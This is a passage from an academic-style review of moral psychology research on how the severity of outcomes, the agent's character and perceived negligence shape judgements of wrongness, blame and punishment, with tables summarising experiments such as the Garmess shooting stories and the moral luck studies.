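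Some acts reveal more about the agent's character than others. According to Uhlmann and colleagues, people learn more about character from bad acts than from good ones, since someone who gives to charity may only want to look generous. People also learn more from acts that are rare or extreme, that the agent chose quickly, or that have no innocent explanation. None of these features depends on how much harm the act does. Participants in one study thought that a manager who mistreats only his black employees reveals more about his character than one who mistreats all his employees, even though he harms fewer people.

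In the Path Model, character helps people work out what the agent intended or could have prevented. Uhlmann and colleagues argue that people are often trying to judge character itself, so it could still matter after they know everything about the act. People can therefore judge the act and the person differently. In one study, a hospital administrator bought equipment that would save many lives in future instead of paying for one boy's operation. Participants praised the decision but thought less of the administrator's character, apparently because the choice seemed to show a lack of empathy.

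*Moral signals, public outrage, and immaterial harms* (Tannenbaum, Uhlmann and Diermeier, 2011) tested whether a less harmful act could lead people to judge the agent's character more harshly. In the study's scenario, a man learns that his girlfriend of eight years has been unfaithful, and in a rage he beats up either her or her cat. Each of 273 adults read one version and rated either the act or the man on scales from 0 to 100. Ratings of the act combined how immoral, blameworthy and deserving of punishment it was. Ratings of the man combined how cruel and sadistic he was and how unlikely to have normal human feelings.

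| Average rating (higher is worse) | He beats his girlfriend | He beats her cat |
|---|---|---|
| The act | 80.0 | 73.0 |
| His character | 51.0 | 61.4 |

Participants thought beating the girlfriend was the worse act, but they thought less of the man who beat the cat. Of 68 students who compared the two men side by side, 76 per cent showed the same split. The students also thought beating a cat was rarer, but this did not account for the difference.

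In another experiment in the same paper, 81 participants considered a company choosing between two candidates for chief executive. One asked for $2 million a year, and the other asked for $1 million and a signing bonus worth $40,000. When the bonus was cash, participants preferred the cheaper candidate. When it was a marble table, they preferred the other candidate, who would cost almost $1 million more, and this preference was stronger if the table was to be carved with the portrait of the candidate requesting it. Participants thought that asking for a table revealed more about the candidate than asking for cash did. This belief explained only about a fifth of the effect on how they judged the candidates, so something else about the request must also have put them off.

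In *The Pipeline Project* (Schweinsberg, Madan and colleagues, 2015), 25 research groups repeated ten studies that Uhlmann and his collaborators had not yet published, six of which tested the person-centred approach. Of the ten findings, six held up by every criterion, two were not supported, one was smaller than in the original study, and one appeared only in the country where the original study was done. The project did not include the cat experiment, which had already been published.

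These cases are the hardest for the claim that severity prevails. When a worse outcome brings more blame, people may be responding to the harm itself or to what it suggests about the agent, and it takes careful experiments to tell which. The man who beat the cat was judged to be a worse person than the man who beat his girlfriend, even though he did less harm. Giving severity more weight can't explain this, because that would only make the man who beat his girlfriend look worse. What people learned about the man must have counted for more than the difference in harm.

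Someone who believes that severity prevails can reply that this holds only for judgements of character. Participants rated the more harmful act as worse, and those ratings included blame and punishment. Uhlmann and Zhu likewise say that judgements of acts focus more on the degree of harm, while judgements of people focus more on their traits. The two beatings may also differ too little in severity to be a fair test. The marble table case avoids that problem, but choosing an executive partly involves predicting how well each candidate will do the job. Participants expected the candidate who wanted the table to make worse decisions, so they may have paid the extra million to avoid a larger loss later.

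## The view that the situation sets the weights

People rated beating a girlfriend as a worse act than beating a cat, but they rated the man who beat the cat as the worse person. Which consideration mattered most depended on the question, and some researchers think it also depends on the situation. On their view, people care about the agent, the deed and the harm, but none of the three always matters most. A white lie at dinner and a lie to a murderer differ in how much weight people give each of the three, or in how people reach a verdict.

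### Three quick evaluations

*The ADC of moral judgment* (Dubljevic and Racine, 2014) proposes that people find it hard to work out how much praise or blame someone deserves, so they use *attribute substitution*, answering easier questions instead. Someone who wonders whether a city is dangerous, for example, may go by how easily a recent crime comes to mind. In moral cases, people ask whether the agent has virtues or vices, whether the deed was right or wrong, and whether the consequences were good or bad. The model, named ADC after agent, deed and consequences, holds that people answer each question through a separate unconscious process and rapidly combine the answers into one intuitive judgement.

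The model could also explain why moral philosophers have argued for so long. Virtue ethics focuses on character, deontology on duties and forbidden acts, and consequentialism on the good and harm that result. According to Dubljević and colleagues, each theory has intuitive appeal because it rests on one of the three evaluations that people already make.

The model's notation gives each component a plus or a minus. *Cooperative behavior in the workplace*, a study that applies the model to jobs, gives the example of a courageous woman who jumps into a pond to save a drowning baby, and everyone survives. All three components are positive, [A+], [D+] and [C+], and so is the moral judgement, [MJ+]. The table shows the combinations, including mixed ones, for which Dubljević and colleagues give a result, with an illustration of each.

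| Agent | Deed | Consequences | Judgement | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | + | The woman rescues the baby |
| + | + | − | + | She jumps in, but the baby dies |
| − | + | + | + | A man who only wants a reward rescues the baby |
| + | − | + | + | A kind person lies to a killer and saves the victim |
| − | − | − | − | A man pushes the baby in out of spite, and it drowns |

Dubljević and colleagues offer the mixed results as tendencies, such as that people "may be more likely to excuse" a bad outcome when a good person did the right thing. They don't state a majority-vote rule, though one would fit all three mixed cases, which each have two pluses and a positive verdict. Such a rule would also ignore how bad the harm is, since [C−] covers both a bruise and a death. The model needs quantities to express the idea that severity outweighs the agent.

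### From signs to weights

One way to supply them is to score each component from −1 to +1 and let its weight depend on the stakes, *s*:

judgement = w_A(s) × A + w_D(s) × D + w_C(s) × C

Suppose the weights for agent, deed and consequences are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 when little is at stake, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 when lives are at stake. A good person does the right thing and it turns out badly, so the agent and the deed each score +1 and the consequences score −1. The judgement is 0.3 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.6 at low stakes and 0.1 + 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.2 at high stakes. The scores are the same in both cases, so the change in weights alone makes the judgement negative. With these scores, the judgement is positive only if the combined weight of agent and deed exceeds the weight of the consequences.

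This formula is a reconstruction. In the model, people make three evaluations and combine them, but Dubljević and colleagues did not propose this sum as a theory of how people do so. They estimated a coefficient for each component to analyse ratings, and they included interactions that the sum leaves out. In their 2018 experiments, the deed had the largest effect in a low-stakes story and the consequences in a high-stakes one. They then added that the strength of the components seems to be "context-sensitive", but did not say how the stakes should change the weights.

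A difference between ratings of mild and severe harm is not enough to show that the weights vary. A death may lower a rating more than a bruise because people give consequences more weight when a life is at stake, or because the weight is constant and a death gets a much worse score. Comparing the effect of the agent's motive at low and high stakes can help to separate these explanations. With the invented weights above, changing the motive from good to bad lowers the judgement by 0.6 at low stakes but only 0.2 at high stakes, whereas constant weights would make the two drops equal.

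The sum also treats the three scores as independent, and they may not be. If a death convinces people that a driver was careless, it lowers A as well as C. Dubljević and colleagues found something similar when they tried out their story about the man who may have syphilis. Several people read that he had been loyal to his wife but now lied to her, and the lie made them suspect that he had merely lacked the chance to cheat.

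A model whose weights can change with the situation will also fit almost any result, unless something fixes the weights in advance. *Morality on the road*, a test of the model in low-stakes traffic stories, predicted that the deed would matter most, then the agent, then the consequences, but it called this order tentative. The three signs do not imply this order, and a different one would have fit the basic model equally well.

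### Rules that hold up to a point

A strict deontologist would refuse to lie even to the killer. *Threshold deontology* is a milder position, which Wu, Ren and colleagues, in *Resource-rational moral judgment*, describe as following deontology until the consequences become bad enough, and consequentialism after that. Philosophers proposed it as an account of what people ought to do, and dispute whether any threshold can be justified. It can also describe how people judge, whether or not they are right to judge that way. In that form, the condition is:

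breaking the rule is acceptable if H > T

H is the harm that breaking the rule would avert, and T is the threshold for that rule. Someone who only compared harms would accept breaking the rule whenever H was greater than the harm that breaking it would cause, *c*. T is higher than *c*, so when H is between the two, people reject breaking the rule even though it would do more good than harm.

Suppose the driver rushing a passenger to hospital comes to a red light. Running it carries an expected harm of 2 units, and the threshold is 50. Waiting would cause 5 units of harm to a passenger with a sprained wrist and 1,000 to one with a severed artery. A person who only compared harms would run the light for either passenger, but with the threshold, only the severed artery justifies running it.

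Unlike in the weighted sum, making the injury worse changes nothing until it reaches the threshold, where the verdict flips. Averages can hide this. If people's thresholds are spread evenly between 10 and 100, the share who accept running the light will rise steadily as the injury gets worse, although each person changes their mind only once. To detect a threshold, researchers would need the same person's verdicts at several levels of harm, because comparing one mild case with one severe case can't distinguish a threshold from a gradual change. Wu and colleagues cite experiments that support threshold deontology as a description of how people judge, but that support is hard to interpret without such data.

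The inequality has no term for the agent, so H and T are the same whether the driver is frightened for the passenger or has been hoping for an excuse to speed. One could add a higher threshold for people with bad motives, but that would be a new theory. The account also applies only to preventing harm, so it can't be used to decide how much to blame the driver who runs the light and hits a cyclist.

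### When careful thought is worth the effort

In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues (2024) explain why people would follow rules and why they would sometimes stop. *Contractualism* is the view that the right arrangement is one to which everyone affected would agree. Ideally, people would negotiate each case, but they rarely have the time. Levine and colleagues argue that people instead use shortcuts to approximate the agreement they would have reached. One shortcut is to imagine what others would accept, as when a hungry office worker considers whether a colleague would mind losing a granola bar from her desk. People can also add up the benefits and harms to everyone, giving more weight to some people than to others. Applying a familiar rule takes even less effort, because people can do it without predicting what anyone would agree to or what will happen.

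The theory is *resource-rational* because it assumes that people trade accuracy against effort. A rule will sometimes give the wrong answer, which matters little if the mistake is small. When a mistake would be serious, a slower and more accurate method is worth the effort. Levine and colleagues state this prediction in words, but a small calculation shows how it works.

Suppose a rule gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time and takes half a unit of effort, while careful reasoning is right 95 per cent of the time and takes 3.5 units. Let S be the loss from a wrong answer. The expected total loss, counting effort, is 0.20 × S + 0.5 for the rule and 0.05 × S + 3.5 for careful reasoning.

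| Loss from a wrong answer | Cost of following the rule | Cost of reasoning carefully |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 20.5 | 8.5 |

Careful reasoning pays when S is above 20. In general, it pays when

S > extra effort ÷ extra accuracy

which here is 3 ÷ 0.15 = 20. Levine and colleagues also expect more effort in unusual situations, which rules fit badly. If the rule's accuracy falls to 60 per cent, the extra accuracy is 0.35 and careful reasoning pays from about 9. A short deadline could have the opposite effect. If haste reduces the accuracy of careful reasoning from 95 to 85 per cent, while the rule stays at 80, the stakes have to exceed 60 before it is worth the trouble. So an agent in an urgent case might sensibly fall back on a rule even though the harm is severe. A reader judging that agent at leisure is under no such pressure.

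Reasoning more carefully is different from giving harm more weight. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with ten tokens, each worth $1 to one person and $2 to another. Giving all ten to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the first person would never agree to it. A standard solution from bargaining theory maximises the product of the two people's gains, which means giving each person five tokens. This lowers the total to $15 but raises the product from zero to 5 × 10 = 50. If contractualism is the ideal, higher stakes should make people look harder for terms that everyone could accept.

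This theory differs from threshold deontology in cases where careful reasoning supports the rule. Under threshold deontology, high enough stakes would still override the rule, whereas this theory gives no reason to expect higher stakes to weaken it. Wu and colleagues found that people became more willing to break a rule as the stakes rose, in one story about a medical queue and another about painting neighbours' doors. They designed both stories so that careful reasoning could favour breaking the rule.

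Someone who misjudges a story in such an experiment loses nothing, however many lives the story puts at risk, so the theory's prediction assumes that people respond to fictional stakes much as they would to real ones. It also assumes that following rules takes less effort than the alternatives. If so, hurried or distracted people should rely on rules more. Wu and colleagues report that some experiments found this, while others found no effect or the reverse. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026), a commentary on the theory, argues that computational capacity alone does not determine which process people use, and that judgements made without much calculation persist and influence others. Levine and colleagues have since revised parts of the theory in a reply to their commentators.

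The agent matters indirectly in this theory. Levine and colleagues argue that people read an action as a sign of how much the agent values them in general, and that anger is partly a demand to be valued more. A friend who forgets to pass on a message may offend without causing harm. But the theory is not meant to explain admiration for virtues such as courage or prudence when they affect nobody else.

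### Moral intensity

The management scholar Thomas Jones reached a related idea from business ethics, where researchers had tried to explain unethical decisions by the traits of the decision-makers and their companies. In 1991, as *Putting the Pieces Back Together* explains, Jones argued that features of the issue itself also affect whether people recognise a moral problem, how they judge it, what they intend to do, and what they do. He called these features *moral intensity* and divided them into six dimensions.

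Kusyk and Schwartz (2025), in *Moral Intensity*, reviewed 125 empirical papers to see how regularly each dimension was related to those four stages.

| Dimension | Meaning | Relationship with ethical decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude of consequences | How much harm or benefit results in total | Consistent |
| Social consensus | How widely people agree that the act is wrong or right | Consistent |
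| Probability of effect | How likely the act is to happen and have the expected result | Moderate |
| Temporal immediacy | How soon the consequences begin | Moderate |
| Concentration of effect | How few people bear a given amount of harm | Moderate |
| Proximity | How close the decision maker feels to those affected | Weak |

Severity therefore has better support than immediacy. But Kusyk and Schwartz classified papers by their results, so they ranked the relationships by how dependable they are, not by how large. The findings also cover all four stages, and a feature that makes people notice a problem may not change how they judge it. Moderate support for immediacy also doesn't show that urgency matters, since a harm can be distant and still leave little time to act. Kusyk and Schwartz describe the overall evidence as equivocal and question whether the six dimensions belong together.

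Moral intensity can also count for or against the same kind of act. A lie to a regulator is harder to justify if it would cause deaths, and easier if it would prevent them. Jones's dimensions indicate how much an issue requires a moral response, but not what that response should be.

### Where the accounts disagree

All four accounts allow severe harm to matter more than mild harm, so finding that it does is not enough to decide between them. They differ on what changes as the harm grows and on the agent's role.

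| Account | What changes as the harm grows | Part played by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, deed and consequence model, with weights that vary | Consequences get more weight | Character and intentions have their own weight, which may shrink |
| Threshold deontology | The rule holds, then gives way | None |
| Resource-rational judgement | People switch to more accurate methods | Indirect, through what the act reveals about how the agent values others |
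| Moral intensity | The issue demands more of a moral response | None among the six dimensions |

Only the agent, deed and consequence model makes the agent's character a separate part of every judgement, so only that model bears directly on whether severity reduces the influence of character. Even in that model, the reduction follows from the reconstructed weights, so an experiment that found no change in the agent's effect would be evidence against those weights but not against the three evaluations.

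Resource-rational judgement could even imply the opposite, that the agent should count for more in severe cases. If working out someone's motives takes effort, people should put in more effort when a mistake would be serious. Levine and colleagues do not make this prediction, and it would not hold if the motive were already obvious. Most vignettes state the motive outright, so they are a poor test of the idea.

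## Do worse outcomes raise blame when carelessness is held fixed?

If a death leads people to blame a driver more only because it makes them think the driver was careless, it should not affect blame once they agree on how careless the driver was. If people also react to the death itself, some extra blame should remain. Psychologists have tried to hold carelessness fixed in several ways, and the results depend largely on whether they ask about blame or punishment.

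### The size of the effect

Malle and colleagues cite an average correlation of 0.17 between severity and blame from Robbennolt's 2000 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies). Nobes and colleagues report that the average correlation with responsibility was only 0.08. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in ratings that goes with severity, which is about 3 per cent for blame and less than 1 per cent for responsibility. If half of a group reads about a mild accident and half about a severe one, a correlation of 0.17 means that a randomly chosen reader of the severe version will give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the mild version about 60 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no effect. With a correlation of 0.08, the figure is about 55 per cent.

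Averages like these can hide large effects. Nobes and Martin told participants about a driver who steers through a pile of leaves. When the pile hid some sticks, 3.1 per cent of participants gave her a jail sentence, but when it hid two children, 79.8 per cent wanted her jailed for at least several months. These outcomes differ about as much as outcomes can, however, and Nobes and Martin asked about punishment, which Robbennolt's two averages do not cover.

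Kupfer and colleagues review many newer experiments but don't pool their results. Kneer and Skoczeń do pool results in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (2023), but only from ten of their own experiments. They measure effects with *d*, the difference between two average ratings divided by the typical spread of the ratings. Psychologists usually treat a *d* of 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. Robbennolt's average for blame corresponds to a *d* of about 0.35.

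### Garmess with a gun, a bat or no weapon

In the original experiment, people blamed Peter Garmess more for shooting a family friend in his daughter's bedroom than for shooting a burglar. In 1992, Enzle and Hawkins tested whether this happened only because firing a gun at a shadow is so reckless. In half of their stories, Garmess swings a baseball bat instead, which participants rated as less negligent. In those stories, they blamed him equally whether the friend or the burglar died. Enzle and Hawkins concluded that consequences add to blame only when the agent was seriously negligent.

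Mazzocco, Alicke and Davis got a different result in 2004. Their participants blamed Garmess more for killing the friend whichever weapon he used. The researchers then tested a version in which Garmess has no weapon and only calls out, but Drake still dies. Participants blamed him slightly more if Drake was innocent, although Garmess could hardly have foreseen that calling out would kill anyone.

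Nobes and colleagues found a third pattern when they repeated the comparison between gun and bat with 300 people, most of them British. In their story, the innocent victim is the daughter's boyfriend, who has her keys and has come to collect some of her things.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of an innocent victim on blame: gun | Effect of an innocent victim on blame: bat |
|---|---|---|---|
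| Enzle and Hawkins | Canadian | More blame | No difference |
| Mazzocco and colleagues | American | More blame | More blame |
| Nobes and colleagues, first experiment | Mostly British | No difference | More blame |

Attitudes to weapons may explain part of this. Few people in Britain own guns or play baseball, so British readers may have found the gun shocking and seen the bat as a weapon too. Average blame was also about 7 out of 10 when Garmess used the gun, and it never went much higher in any of the three studies. Chance may also have played a part, because Enzle and Hawkins had only 104 participants for four versions of the story and could easily have missed a modest effect of the outcome when Garmess used the bat.

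The story's wording also affected the ratings. Earlier researchers had presented the story as Garmess's own testimony, which readers might not believe. When Nobes and colleagues used this wording, participants rated the gun as only slightly more wrong than the bat, with averages of 5.62 and 5.04. When the story stated the events as facts, the gap was wider, with averages of 6.32 and 4.25.

In a second experiment, with 241 people, Nobes and colleagues made the differences between versions much larger. Either the boyfriend dies, or a burglar runs off unharmed and the police arrest him a few days later. Garmess has a gun, a bat or no weapon. When unarmed, he only calls out, which startles the other man, who falls down the stairs. Participants rated Garmess's negligence on a scale from 0 to 10, and the average was 6.96 with the gun, 5.06 with the bat and 1.31 without a weapon. The next table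 shows how much of the variation in each rating the outcome explained.

| Rating | Gun | Bat | Unarmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | 24% | 29% | 1% |
| Wrongness | 30% | 39% | 4% |
| Blame | 31% | 18% | 3% |
| Punishment | 56% | 54% | 2% |

None of the effects for the unarmed Garmess was statistically significant. People who saw little carelessness judged him much the same whether or not anyone died, as Enzle and Hawkins would expect. Mazzocco and colleagues should have expected a larger effect than they had found, because one version now had no death. But only 81 people judged the unarmed Garmess, too few for a correlation as large as Robbennolt's average for blame to be significant, so this result does not rule out a small direct effect.

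### Which comes first, blame or negligence

Nobes and colleagues used *mediation analysis* to find out how much of the outcome's effect went through perceived negligence. This method splits an effect into the part that goes along with a change in another rating and the remainder. In the first experiment, participants gave Garmess 2.00 points more punishment for killing the boyfriend than for killing the burglar. The researchers attributed 1.66 of these points to perceived negligence. Each extra point of perceived negligence went with about 0.66 more points of punishment, so participants must have rated Garmess about 2.5 points more negligent when the boyfriend died.

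The table gives the results for both experiments. In the first, the effect is the difference between killing the boyfriend and killing the burglar. In the second, it is the change per point of severity, which participants rated from 0 to 10.

| Judgement | First experiment: total effect | First experiment: left over | Second experiment: total effect | Second experiment: left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
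| Wrongness | 1.76 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Blame | 1.12 | −0.59 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Punishment | 2.00 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.24 |

The analysis also adjusted for how much participants thought Garmess intended the outcome and, in the second experiment, how much they thought he caused it. After these adjustments, more than half of the effect on punishment remained in the second experiment, compared with about a quarter of the effect on wrongness and a fifth of the effect on blame. The remaining effect on blame was not statistically significant.

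These figures seem to favour the negligence account, but the analysis assumes that people judge negligence first. In Alicke's model, people blame Garmess for the death and then call him negligent to justify the blame. Suppose that the outcome correlates at 0.4 with both negligence ratings and blame ratings, and that the two ratings correlate at 0.8 with each other. A mediation analysis that put negligence first would attribute 76 per cent of the outcome's effect on blame to negligence, and one that put blame first would attribute 76 per cent of the outcome's effect on negligence to blame. Because the percentages are the same, the analysis could not show which judgement came first.

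The actual results are less symmetrical, and in the first experiment they favour the explanation that a worse outcome raises blame by making the agent seem more negligent. The boyfriend's death raised negligence ratings by more than two points but blame by only 1.12, so it is hard to see how the rise in blame could explain the whole rise in negligence ratings. Nobes and colleagues also ran the analyses with blame before negligence and found more support for their own order. Still, Alicke's model starts with a quick emotional reaction, which nobody measured here, and the final blame rating may be a poor substitute for it.

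The figure of −0.59 is another reason for caution. Taken literally, it means that people who think Garmess equally negligent in both versions blame him less for killing the boyfriend than for killing the burglar. More plausibly, the analysis compares stricter readers with more lenient ones. Someone who thinks Garmess very negligent for killing a burglar is probably strict, whereas even a lenient reader may give the same rating when the boyfriend dies. Among people who give the same negligence rating, those who read about the burglar could therefore blame Garmess more because they are stricter.

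The changes of weapon are better evidence because the researchers controlled them. Taking away the gun lowered perceived negligence and every other judgement, which suggests that negligence can affect blame. But this doesn't show that the outcome affects blame through negligence. A more direct test is to stop the outcome from changing how negligent the agent seems and see whether the outcome still affects blame.

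### Judging lucky and unlucky agents side by side

One way to test this is to ask people to judge agents who behaved identically but whose behaviour had different outcomes. In *No luck for moral luck*, Kneer and Machery told participants about Anna, who leaves her two-year-old son standing by the bath for five minutes while she answers the phone. She comes back to find him drowned. Beth does the same and finds her son where she left him. In one group, 196 people each judged only one of the mothers, and in another, 95 people judged both.

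| Judgement | Effect of outcome (*d*), judged separately | Effect of outcome (*d*), judged side by side | Same rating for both mothers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| Permissibility | 0.26 | 0.06 | 96% |
| Blame | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| Punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

When people saw only one mother, the effect on blame was close to Robbennolt's average. When they saw both, most thought the mothers equally blameworthy, but about a third gave them different punishments. Kneer and Machery found a similar pattern with a toymaker who doesn't test his paint for lead. Of the people who compared a toymaker whose puppets killed three children with one whose paint turned out to be safe, 83 per cent blamed the two equally, but only 55 per cent punished them equally.

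In a further experiment, 566 people each judged only one of the mothers and then answered questions about the danger. They did not think Anna had known more about the risk than Beth. But they agreed more strongly that Anna *should* have believed an accident was likely, with an average of 5.72 out of 7 against 5.18 for Beth. They also rated an accident as more probable in Anna's case, at 59 per cent against 47 per cent in Beth's.

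Kneer and Machery conclude that, contrary to what philosophers have often assumed, most people don't blame the unlucky agent more when they compare the two cases directly. They therefore think little of the supposed puzzle about moral luck remains. One could object that seeing the mothers together makes it obvious that only luck separates them, so people may give equal ratings in order to look consistent. However, about three-quarters of people also agreed with the general principle when they had not read any stories first. These results are good evidence about what people believe on reflection, but weaker evidence about how someone reacts on hearing only that Anna's son has drowned, which is how people usually learn of an accident.

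### Telling people how likely the harm was

Kneer and Skoczeń tried to stop the outcome from changing how likely the harm seemed. In their main story, a strawberry farmer, Ms Russel, houses her workers near a river that flooded two years ago. This year she spends money meant for flood barriers on the workers' kitchens. Either the river stays low, or a sudden storm floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children.

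| What participants read or did | Effect on blame (*d*) | Effect on punishment (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Read one ending | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| Estimated the chance of a flood, then read one ending | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Read both endings and learned which one happened | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Read one ending and an expert's estimate of a 5% chance | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Compared two farmers with different endings | 0.49 | 0.63 |

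Estimating the risk in advance made little difference to the outcome's effect on blame. Kneer and Skoczeń found no reliable reduction when they combined these results with those for a second story, about a driver who speeds through an intersection. Reading both endings reduced the effect more. In that experiment, the outcome had an effect of 0.94 on blame and 1.22 on punishment among a new group who read only one ending. Knowing the alternative roughly halved the effect on blame and cut the effect on punishment by almost two-thirds.

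These experiments come closest to holding carelessness fixed when participants read the expert's estimate. Once they had read it, the deaths no longer significantly affected how likely they thought the flood had been or how negligent they thought Ms Russel was. The deaths still raised blame, but the effect fell by almost half. In the intersection story, the effect on blame fell less, from 0.52 to 0.40.

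The remaining effect could be a direct reaction to the deaths, but participants who doubted the expert could still have treated the deaths as evidence of danger. More than half of all participants put the chance of a flood above the expert's figure of 5 per cent. A difference of 0.28 in perceived negligence also remained. It was not statistically significant in a group of 169 people, but it could explain some of the extra blame.

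This experiment is also better evidence about causal order than the mediation analyses are, because the researchers supplied the estimate of risk. If people called Ms Russel negligent only to justify blame they had already assigned, changing their view of the risk should not have changed that blame much. Alicke could reply that he expects less distortion when the evidence is clear, and an expert's figure leaves people less room to exaggerate her carelessness.

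### Accidents in other societies

Most participants in these experiments were British or American. In 2016, Barrett and colleagues compared several small-scale societies and found that they differed widely in how much intentions and outcomes affected moral judgements. McNamara and colleagues' 2019 findings from Fiji about accidents and failed attempts fit this pattern. If people in some societies give outcomes much more weight than intentions, the small direct effects in the Garmess and bath stories may not hold everywhere.

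Both teams used the story of the man who trips at a party, so Nobes and colleagues object to both studies that he may have seemed careless. Researchers could test this by adding a version in which he trips despite watching where he is going. If Yasawans judged that man just as harshly, carelessness would be less likely to explain their judgements.

Another explanation is that some cultures discourage people from guessing what others are thinking, which anthropologists call the "opacity of mind". Kupfer and colleagues include this among the cultural features associated with differences in how much mental states matter in moral judgement. This explanation is compatible with the objection about carelessness, because people who won't speculate about a man's thoughts can still see whether he was looking where he was going.

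Differences between age groups make the objection more plausible. According to Kupfer and colleagues, people aged about 60 to 90 condemn accidental harms more than younger adults do and infer more negligence. These older adults may expect people to take more care, but someone who measured only their condemnation might conclude that they give less weight to the agent's state of mind.

### Wrongness, blame and punishment

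Most of severity's effect on wrongness ratings disappears when people judge the agent equally careless. In the second Garmess experiment, the remaining effect was 0.10 points per point of severity, so moving from the bottom to the top of the severity scale would add about one point to a rating out of 10. That is a little more than Cushman's two-process model allows, in which judgements of wrongness depend almost entirely on the agent's mental states.

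The measured effect of the outcome on blame depends partly on how the question is worded. Cushman asked how much blame Jenny deserves, and found that the outcome affected blame about as much as punishment. Kneer and Machery asked how blameworthy Anna was *for leaving her son alone*, and found that the outcome affected blame about as much as wrongness. A drunk driver who gets home safely can be blamed for driving drunk, but not for an injury. If participants took Cushman's question to include blame for the burn itself, the outcome would matter more. But Kneer and Skoczeń also asked about the act, and the outcome still had a small effect on blame even after participants were given the expert's estimate.

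Punishment still depends on the outcome in every design that Kneer and Skoczeń tried, with pooled effects above 0.56. The Garmess experiments suggest that this effect depends on negligence. Participants gave the unarmed Garmess little punishment even when the boyfriend died. When an armed Garmess only scared off a burglar, most people gave him little or no punishment, however negligent they thought he was. Nobes and colleagues conclude that most people punish accidents only if the agent was negligent *and* someone got hurt. Under that rule, luck would mainly help careless people who happen to do no harm, since careful people would get little punishment even after a bad outcome.

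Nobes and colleagues suggest that people punish harmful accidents because doing so discourages others from letting similar accidents happen, even if the punishers think only about what the agent deserves. They call this explanation speculative, and their experiments did not test it.

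## Does the agent count for less when more is at stake?

People can blame a driver more after a death than after a bruise and still care just as much about why the driver was speeding. To find out whether the agent counts for less in severe cases, researchers have to vary both the agent and the harm and see whether the agent's effect shrinks as the harm gets worse. Few experiments do this, and their results differ, partly because they varied different things about the agent: a motive, an intention, a history of selfish choices, or whether the agent was a person or a machine.

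### A possible infection and a hijacked plane

Dubljević and colleagues compared a low-stakes story with a high-stakes one. They wrote seven stories but dropped five because they were implausible or confusing, or did not make the agent, deed and consequences seem better or worse as intended. In the low-stakes story, the loyal or unfaithful husband who may have syphilis either tells his wife what the doctor said or lies. Two weeks later he learns either that he is healthy or that he is ill and his wife has the first symptoms. In the high-stakes story, the hijacking, the martial arts instructor wants either to protect innocent people or to keep the stolen jewels. He either calms the thief or cripples him, and the four passengers and the pilot either live or die.

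In the first experiment, 525 people read all eight versions of the syphilis story and rated from 1 to 10 how morally acceptable the man's conduct was. Telling the truth raised the average rating by 4.44 points, compared with 1.86 for loyalty and 0.55 for a good test result. People who see eight nearly identical stories may exaggerate the differences between them, so in the second experiment 786 new participants read only one version of each story.

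| Effect on acceptability, in points | Syphilis | Hijacked plane |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 2.05 | 0.50 |
| Deed | 4.17 | 1.46 |
| Consequences | 1.21 | 2.93 |

In the syphilis story, the deed again mattered most and the consequences least. In the plane story, the consequences mattered most and the agent least, and the agent's effect was only a quarter as large as in the syphilis story. The same people judged both stories, so the reversal can't be due to recruiting people with different values.

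Participants also answered a questionnaire about what matters to them in moral questions. Those who put more emphasis on consequences reacted more strongly to the outcome on the plane, but not to the outcome of the syphilis test. Those who put more emphasis on intentions and motives reacted more strongly to the husband's loyalty, but showed no clear sign of reacting more strongly to the instructor's motive.

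The agent's effect also varied within each story, depending on the deed and the outcome. The next table, calculated from the published coefficients, shows how many points a good agent added in each combination.

| Deed and outcome | Husband's loyalty | Instructor's good motive |
|---|---|---|
| Good deed, good outcome | 2.78 | 0.56 |
| Good deed, bad outcome | 3.45 | −0.03 |
| Bad deed, good outcome | 1.48 | 0.59 |
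| Bad deed, bad outcome | 0.06 | 0.90 |

The instructor's motive made a statistically significant difference only when he crippled the thief and everyone died, and even then it changed the average rating by less than a point. The deaths don't explain why his motive mattered so little. Averaged over both deeds, a good motive added 0.44 points when five people died and 0.58 when they lived, and the interaction between motive and outcome was not significant. The limits of the scale don't explain it either, because the average ratings when people died were between 4.1 and 6.5, which left plenty of room for the motive to raise or lower them.

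So whatever reduced the agent's influence was present in every version of the hijacking. It could have been the danger to everyone on board, but the two stories also differ in other ways. Loyalty is a pattern of conduct over years, and it concerns the same wife the man now lies to or is honest with. Wanting to keep some jewels is a momentary motive, and it has less to do with the choice between calming the thief and striking him.

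The stories also differ in whether the agent causes the consequences. The husband's test result stays the same whatever he tells his wife, but the people on the plane live or die "as a result" of what the instructor does. If people react more to harm that an agent causes, as Cushman found for blame, consequences might count for more in the plane story even if less were at stake. The experiment used only one story at each level of stakes, so it can't separate these explanations. Dubljević and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with the interactions, which they say could have changed because of the stakes or because of the particular stories.

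### Were the good and bad agents equally far apart?

The agent may have mattered more in the syphilis story simply because the loyal and unfaithful husbands differed more than the two instructors. A preliminary test gives some idea of this. Dubljević and colleagues asked members of philosophers' mailing lists and networks to rate how "bad", "immoral" or "wrong" the agent, deed or consequences were in different versions of the stories. The table gives the gap between the ratings of the good and bad versions in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings spread. Dividing the effects in the main experiment by these gaps gives the change in acceptability per standard deviation of rated badness.

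| | Syphilis: gap | Syphilis: effect ÷ gap | Plane: gap | Plane: effect ÷ gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 1.13 | 1.8 | 0.74 | 0.7 |
| Deed | 1.43 | 2.9 | 1.16 | 1.3 |
| Consequences | 0.65 | 1.9 | 1.02 | 2.9 |

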